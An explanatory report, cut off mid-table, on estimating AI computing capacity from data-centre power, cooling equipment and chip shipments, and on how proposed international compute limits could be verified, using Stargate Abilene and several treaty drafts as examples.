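# Tracking AI compute through data-centre power, gas turbines and chip shipments

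## What does tracking AI compute by its physical footprint mean?

Tracking AI compute by its physical footprint means estimating how much computing capacity someone has for artificial intelligence from the electricity, cooling equipment, buildings and power plants it depends on, and from shipments of chips. "Compute" means that capacity, and also the total calculation used to build or run an AI model. Outside researchers already routinely make these estimates for large American data centres. It is much less clear whether the same methods could support a rule that limits compute, especially between states that distrust each other.

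### Why anyone would count chips

The capacity comes from AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which manufacturers build for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; Google has its TPUs and Huawei its Ascend chips. Developers use these chips for training and inference, and the same data centre can do both. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips until the model has learned the patterns in it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to answer a user, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per response. A trillion responses therefore take about as much calculation as one training run. ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users would reach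 that total after a thousand prompts each.

Governments have few ways to track what AI developers are doing, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are an unusually good point of intervention because they are physical objects. Large installations are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, chip capacity is quantifiable, and very few firms make chips. They say governments could use compute to see who is able to build what, steer capacity towards some projects rather than others, and enforce prohibitions. One such prohibition is a compute limit, which caps the size of a training run, the capacity of a site or the total stock of chips. Several have been proposed. Sastry and colleagues also point out that some specialised models could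 be dangerous with very little compute, and that monitoring can leak commercial secrets or threaten privacy.

### One data centre, from plan to operation

Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas, is a convenient case because so many of its traces are public. Lancium arranged the land and the grid connection, Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI runs its models on them, so each company holds a different part of the record. The stages also overlap, since ground work began before some of the orders were placed.

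Equipment orders can be traced through the manufacturer and the buyer. GE Vernova (2025), which makes gas turbines, announced in July 2025 that Crusoe had ordered 29 of them, ten in December 2024 and nineteen in June 2025, for nearly 1 gigawatt (GW) in all. The announcement doesn't name the site. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the project's power supply, infers that most or all of the order could be going to Abilene, because this gigawatt plus 180 megawatts (MW) of other turbines comes close to the site's planned 1.2 GW. That is a reasonable guess, but by January 2026 Crusoe had finished only 360 MW of turbines there. Engineers call such on-site plants behind-the-meter generation, because the power reaches the site without passing through the utility's meter.

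The request for a grid connection goes to the grid operator, in this case ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid and keeps an interconnection queue, a list of projects waiting for permission to connect. Crusoe (2025) gave the size of the Abilene connection as 1.2 GW. A request does not mean that a project is using power, and ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview June 2026* (2026) separates approved projects that are not yet operating from those it classes as "observed energized", which it measures by the highest consumption they have actually reached. Plans also change. Crusoe expected the first two buildings to have power in the first half of 2025, but they did not get it until September. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI data centres, reports that OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW and then dropped the idea. Microsoft has since taken up the adjacent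 900 MW site with Crusoe.

State and local authorities hold the permit records. Turbines and diesel backup generators pollute the air, so Crusoe had to apply to the Texas environmental regulator in January 2025. Such applications are often the most informative documents an outsider can get. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says they can contain blueprints, the number of buildings, the capacity of each generator and the owner's name. Crusoe's application for the Abilene site includes blueprints. A separate state building filing gave an expected completion date for the halls in the second building. Other places publish less, and some put nothing online.

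Construction is the stage that can be tracked without anyone's paperwork, because commercial satellite firms sell images of it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024 and finds chillers in place beside Building 1 in June 2025. It judges that the building was complete in September, partly because the cars outside were parked in neat rows while trucks and machinery still surrounded the building next door. The chillers matter most because AI hardware produces so much heat that removing it requires large machines outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs, in a cabinet little more than two metres tall, draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

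Chip deliveries are harder to track. OpenAI said that Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, but gave no quantity. Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that 64,000 chips would arrive by the end of 2026, while Notebookcheck's *Oracle signs $40 billion deal for 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips* reports more than six times as many. OpenAI told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the machines, so Oracle and presumably Nvidia have the true figure. Crusoe's wording is also unclear. It designed each building for up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so this literally means up to 3.6 million GPUs per building, but in Epoch AI's experience, people who write this usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Eight buildings would then hold up to 400,000, which agrees with the larger press figure.

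Power draw comes last, and only the operator and whoever reads the meter have a record of it. Without that record, outsiders can mistake a finished building for a working one. Epoch AI listed Buildings 3 and 4 as running from 1 April 2026, and they looked complete in the March images. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction of the start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI extrapolated its date for the remaining two, about 1 November, from how long an earlier building took to go from the same visible stage to operation.

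Governments are only now starting to collect the meter data systematically. The US federal energy statistics agency, EIA (2026), launched voluntary pilot surveys in March. In November it proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Governments don't always publish the data they collect. The European Commission keeps the energy use of individual data centres confidential, as AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports.

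### Units, with one building as the example

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing capacity, so researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power.

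Building 1 at Abilene holds roughly 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 127,000 H100e, so each of these newer chips counts as about two and a half H100s. Its IT power is 103 MW, and Epoch AI's best estimate of its facility power is 147 MW, which gives a PUE of about 1.4 (147 / 103). This is a peak PUE, the ratio of two capacities. PUE is usually calculated from energy used over a period, which tends to give a lower figure because cooling draws the most power on hot days; Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025.

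Multiplying by eight buildings gives 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1,180 MW of facility power, so one source can correctly describe the site as 824 MW and another as 1.2 GW. Oracle's 200 MW in April was also IT power, and Epoch AI put the matching facility power at about 300 MW. Mixing up the two measures causes an error of about 40 per cent, separate from any error in the estimates themselves.

A data centre's compute depends on its chips as well as its power. According to Epoch AI's figures for the largest known sites, Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but less compute (818,000 H100e against 1,112,000). The two sites use different chips, so converting watts to H100e requires assumptions about the hardware.

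FLOP and FLOP/s are also easy to confuse. FLOP counts the operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. At its theoretical peak, Building 1 performs about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so it would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under five days. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of the peak. A tenth of the building could do the same work in ten times as long, so a limit on the size of a site is not the same as a limit on the size of a training run.

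All of these figures are capacities, and actual draw is lower. Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which for Building 1 would mean between 88 and 118 MW. Counting chillers in overhead images therefore gives an upper limit on how much the building could compute, while evidence of how much it actually computed has to come from measuring the power flowing in.

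### Four things a verifier may want to know

A verifier, someone who checks that others keep to a limit, might ask how many AI chips exist, where they are, how much they run, or what they run. These questions are easy to confuse, and the physical footprint is much better evidence for some than for others.

Physical footprint is poor evidence of how many chips exist. A chip in a warehouse draws no power and needs no chiller, and adding up known sites falls well short of the total. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. To calculate that share, Epoch AI had to take the total from its estimates of chip sales. Production and sales records are the natural source for the number of chips, though they include some that nobody can match to an owner or a site.

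The physical footprint is most useful for locating data centres. Together, cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Some big sites are exceptions, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Small sites are a more general problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect detection to get much harder below roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, or about 10 MW. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of looking for data centres.

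A data centre's energy use over time indicates how much its chips run. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre should be enough to estimate the number of FLOP performed, though they acknowledge that coarse measurements may catch only large violations of an agreement.

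Observers can learn almost nothing about what chips are running from the outside of a building. The public knows that the first racks at Abilene did both training and inference only because OpenAI said so; satellite images could not have distinguished the two. It is often unclear whose work the chips are doing, because AI companies rent capacity under secret contracts. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. A training run that breaks the rules inside a legal data centre may not change anything that a satellite can photograph.

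### A cooperative company and a rival state

Most of what outsiders know about Abilene comes from parties that were willing to talk or that Texas law required to make filings. Even these disclosures can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with satellite images for a site in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

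A company that cooperates with its own government can hand over meter readings, chip inventories and, if pressed, logs of what it ran. The site is declared, and the verifier checks the declaration. A rival state controls its own meters, permit office and grid operator's queue, and may also have undeclared sites. The verifier then has to rely on national technical means, an arms-control term for ways of checking another country without its consent. Wasil and colleagues include satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among these, and for most they also describe a way to evade detection. A state might, for example, bury a data centre, pump its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant where its consumption would not stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten are stricter about energy monitoring, which they think requires the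 utility's cooperation, while satellites can be used without anyone's cooperation.

Outsiders have estimated the computing capacity of some sites in rival states. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. An agreement could also make some of the missing records available again. Wasil and colleagues point to the START nuclear treaties as a model for promises to exchange data and not to interfere with satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty, notes that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share it more readily.

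## Which compute limits have been proposed, and what would a verifier need to know?

Most proposed compute limits cap the number of operations a developer may use to train one model, and a few also cap how fast a group of chips may run. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, collected eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 that discuss enforcement in detail. Only four give numbers, while the rest deal mainly with verification methods and leave the size of the limit open.

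### The numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest limits. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), possibly for decades, and would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had already passed that figure by 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, would both ban runs above 10²⁷, about ten times the compute of a recent frontier run.

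| | Draft treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Monitoring or licence for training runs above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on computing speed above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
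| Monitoring or licence for computing speed above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Existing models have a separate limit because developers have openly released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many large ones. Nobody can take those weights back, but a treaty could still forbid large modifications to the models.

Nobody knows where the boundary between safe and dangerous training lies, and Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the number of operations instead. They set their ban slightly below the leading models of 2025 because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of calculation. The choice of limit also matters to a verifier, because the four bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the size of the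 site that could break them.

### From a threshold to a building

Suppose a developer wants to complete a prohibited training run in 100 days on H100s. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which the draft treaty defines its H100-equivalent. (Epoch AI's figure is twice as high because it uses 8-bit numbers.) Assume that the run achieves 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and one chip would therefore complete

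4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing a threshold by this number gives the chips required. For the power, Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kilowatt per H100.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | Draft treaty: monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 29 kW | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models |
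| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | Draft treaty: ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: licence |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | None (a recent frontier run) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban |

Breaking the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 100 days would take rather more than two buildings like those at Abilene. Breaking the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time would take less than a third of a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult below 10 MW, and a site of that size could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Breaking the highest limit would take roughly thirty times as much power as that, and breaking the lowest roughly a thirtieth as much. Satellite images could therefore plausibly help to enforce the highest limits, but they would be little use for finding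 the smallest site that could break the lowest.

The size of the site a developer would need depends on the assumptions, though less than on the choice of limit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of peak performance in their own example, in which 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. On those assumptions, the site needed for 10²⁷ FLOP shrinks to about 117,000 chips and 117 MW. The length of the run makes a bigger difference, since training for 1,000 days instead of 100 needs only a tenth of the chips. A developer who could train a single model across several sites would not need a large building.

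Caps on speed partly deal with the patient developer by making large training runs take longer. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or 100 MW, and the cap in *A Narrow Path* is a tenth of that. At 40 per cent of peak, a site at Aguirre's cap would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at the lower cap would need nearly eight years. Building 1 at Abilene already exceeds both caps. Outside observers can also check a speed cap more easily than a cap on total operations, because they can compare it with a site's capacity without knowing what the site has been doing. This advantage disappears at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, because they draw only about 16 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what one rack of recent Nvidia chips uses.

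### Limits stated in other terms

Some limits apply to buildings rather than operations, such as the local ballot measures on data-centre construction that US voters decided in November 2026. A construction ban is the easiest limit to check by satellite, since an image shows whether construction has started. But it limits compute poorly, because owners of existing data centres can install faster chips and developers refused by one county can build in another.

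OpenAI has proposed limiting capability instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want AI labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of the score falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, and wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

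This comes closer to what Scher and colleagues said they would have preferred. But the score is a property of a model, so a verifier could not learn it by counting chips or chillers. They would need to run the test, or trust someone inside the company who had. Even then, the scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict and lowers the score per piece. Comparing the raw scores would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

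In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes US legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Compute verification is not one of the five, though embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with an employee's access, could in principle see records that satellites cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei supports three bills, including one on chip security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, so Amodei does support a form of tracking, but for export control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei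 says little about international coordination, which Lifland thinks is probably necessary for a slowdown of many years.

A third kind of limit restricts how companies divide their compute between different uses. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that American companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could prove that it was following such a rule. It would log every job with the chips and hours used, sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, 64 per cent of compute goes to improving capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. In a blog post of the same name, Larsen and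 Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

A company could run all its equipment at full power and still comply, so the physical footprint gives no direct evidence of these shares, but it could help an auditor check the total. Dean and Larsen worry in particular about companies using outside compute that never enters the log, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues more generally that unmonitored compute can defeat almost any limit on AI research. If a company's log accounted for 500 MW of chips and its known sites could hold 800 MW, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest. The auditor would need to allow for sites the company might rent to others and chips it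 might not yet have switched on. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company that wants to cheat, but think that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

### What a verifier has to do

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. The task then depends on where a chip is. If it is in a monitored data centre, the verifier has to make sure that nobody uses it for prohibited work, which they call "preventing escape". If it has just left the factory, the verifier has to follow it until it reaches a monitored site ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition"). If someone bought it years ago and never declared it, somebody has to find it ("detecting hidden capacity").

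Several of the methods go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for tracking chips from the point of manufacture, checking a developer's account of a training run by repeating declared work, and protocols that prove what a chip ran while protecting private information. Four later verification studies build on such ideas. Two were mentioned earlier, one by Wasil and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The other two are *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which sets out six layers of verification. The table shows which kinds of evidence each proposal uses, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

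| | Satellite images | Power monitoring to find sites | Register of chip locations | On-site inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aguirre | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wasil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
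| Baker and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monitored sites get the most attention in these proposals, and the draft treaty's system is the most demanding. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each state would have to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not write chips off and secretly keep them. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, while smaller clusters might have to move.

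Inside these facilities, the verifier could use inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, re-run declared work, and measure power, heat and network traffic. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let someone confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes this part of the problem solvable, because cutting the power works even when the verifier can't tell what the chips are computing. Their argument is fair, but it applies only to chips already under the verifier's supervision. Among these proposals, only Aguirre's does not rely on inspectors, preferring licences, remote kill switches and cryptographic proofs of training.

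Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make the essential components, and it hardly depends on the physical footprint. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor and would presume against sales to states outside the agreement.

Satellite images and grid data matter most for finding hidden capacity. Six of the eight proposals use satellites for this and five use power monitoring. Baker and colleagues would measure power inside monitored sites but not use it to search for hidden ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues and Aguirre propose outright bans but include no method for finding undeclared sites, not even physical searches or whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable first as limits fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. The verifier has to search thoroughly only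 once, when states join the agreement, if no new chip can escape tracking, but has to keep searching if chips keep escaping.

Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which seems the most serious gap in their optimistic view of the other two tasks. A government is well placed to find chips on its own territory because it can make owners report them, check distributors' sales records, question technicians and send in the police. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster would control all of these methods. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines the process. Its rivals would then have to rely on national technical means and defectors.

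### Letting inspectors in

Inspection on this scale would be very intrusive. Under the draft treaty, any training run above 10²² FLOP, which three H100s could complete in 100 days, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be physically present. Either side could refuse, so each country could stop even modest projects in the other. The developer would also have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. The body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, so a third country that joined would be giving both of them a full inventory of its AI chips.

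Companies would object because their code is very valuable, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would object because some of their computers do secret work unrelated to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis, but concede that these may get in the way before any technical limit does.

Scher and colleagues reply mainly with precedents, and states have accepted a surprising amount of outside scrutiny. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its staff work under confidentiality rules and can face criminal penalties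 for leaks. There is also precedent for continuous supervision of private companies, at least by their own government. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

The closest parallel to measuring a data centre from outside is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF). For thirteen years, each side could station inspectors around certain former missile factories of the other. They weighed, and in some cases x-rayed, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, but could not go inside the vehicles or the factory. Inspectors could detect missiles this way while the host kept its secrets, because a missile has to leave by the gate, but a training run involves no such shipment. Scher and colleagues think that similar monitoring of a data centre's power, heat and network traffic would give only some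 clues about what it was doing, and that reasonable assurance under their treaty would probably require cameras, inspectors or devices on the chips.

The IAEA comparison has a different weakness. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards as a condition of having nuclear material, whereas the draft treaty would place comparable supervision on the two leading AI powers, in an industry that serves a billion people and also has military value. START I bound two superpowers, but it covered weapons and did not require either side to open its civilian economy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work, and they note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty.

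To protect secrecy, the draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreigners. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat would know to hide its cluster at one of these sites. Scher and colleagues also admit that other parties might find the arrangement unfair.

The draft treaty borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention for suspected sites outside the declared system. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and each state would face at most twenty inspections a year. But an inspection would need consensus on the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to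 stop it. As drafted, the mechanism would work for inspecting smaller states but fail for the United States and China, where inspections matter most.

Countries can use satellites and other national technical means without a council's approval. The draft treaty bans interference with them, a rule taken from Cold War agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and also forbids deliberate concealment. In a serious dispute between the two main rivals, this could be the only way they can still check on each other.

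Earlier negotiators sometimes limited a ban to what they could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues consider a similar approach to chips, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. They acknowledge that each stage would give a state more time to move its chips into sites too small to notice.

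## How is a data centre's power turned into an estimate of its compute?

To estimate a data centre's compute, Epoch AI first measures the cooling equipment outside the buildings to work out how much power the computers inside can use. It then calculates how many chips that power could run and how fast those chips are. Its analysts start with cooling because they often have little direct information about a site's power, as Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

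### Reading a site from above

A search usually starts with a tip. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels about ten metres across, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

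Cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are narrower boxes without fans, in a regular row along a wall. A building the same size as a data centre with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. In the United States, a substation, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a grey concrete yard full of metal frames and cables. Chinese substations are often inside a plain rectangular building, and so are some in the United Arab Emirates, possibly because of the heat.

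Substations can give a rough idea of a site's power. At xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, the FAS study compared a new substation with one of about the same size that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, and inferred a similar capacity. This agreed with the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. The method doesn't always work, because a substation next to a data centre may serve somebody else.

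Air-quality permits give the capacity of a data centre's backup generators. Operators have usually installed enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is a fair estimate of peak power. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than that, and for those sites the estimate would be too low. Permits also record what a company planned when it applied, while photographs show equipment, such as chillers, that has already been installed.

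### From fans to megawatts

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with many small fans, while a cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large ones. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Chillers and towers have separate models. The analysts then calculate:

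IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which means the cooling system has to remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce. For peak PUE, the analysts assume 1.2 at sites run by very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere, unless they have better evidence. If only the facility power is known, say 100 MW, a PUE of 1.2 leaves 83 MW for computing and a PUE of 1.4 leaves 71 MW.

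Sometimes the owner has disclosed the number of chips, and the calculation can run the other way:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this result more than the cooling model but can rarely get it, and uses it mainly to check the cooling estimates.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a machine-learning model to estimate missing power capacities from floor area and climate, because larger buildings generally have more power. That seems reasonable for conventional data centres, but AI racks draw so much more power that two buildings of the same size can have very different power capacities.

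*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks nine ways to determine a site's power and uses the highest-ranked one available. Reported IT power and validated site power come first, followed by estimates from racks, floor space and buildings, then chip counts, and finally ambiguous power figures. The method multiplies by PUE only when the starting figure is IT power, which avoids counting cooling twice.

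### From megawatts to chips

Once the analysts have an IT power figure, they divide it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead is the factor of 1.14 given earlier. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. When it lacks better figures for a server, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack.

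Take a site with 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4, and therefore about 71 MW of IT power. Suppose its chips are of the kind at Abilene and draw 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each. With the overhead, each one needs about 2.1 kW:

71.4 MW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 34,000 chips.

Since each of these is worth about two and a half H100s, the site would have roughly 87,000 H100e. Now suppose that it uses H100s, which draw 700 watts:

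71.4 MW / (0.7 kW × 1.74) ≈ 59,000 chips.

That is over 70 per cent more chips but about a third less compute, for the same building and electricity bill. The estimate also depends on the overhead. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 100,000 H100s at 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, or 1.39 kW each, which is noticeably more than the 1 kW per H100 that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply. At 1.39 kW each, the building would hold only about 51,000 H100s.

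Outsiders usually don't know which chips a site has. Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after it is sold. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mixture of two recent TPU generations. Some of the ownership estimates come from studying data centres, so Epoch AI uses only the ones that don't, to avoid circular reasoning.

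Estimates of a data centre's compute depend heavily on which chips it is assumed to use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that Chinese site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives another Chinese site almost the same power, 169 MW, but only 32,000 H100e, because it assumes Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. Estimates can also differ between buildings at one site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers five buildings, two of them still only planned, with 79 MW of IT power each. It puts the first at about 40,000 H100e and the fifth, due in 2028 with newer TPUs, at about 400,000.

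The table applies the ratios from these estimates to the 71 MW example.

| Chips assumed | Site that supplies the ratio | H100e per MW of IT power | H100e at 71 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
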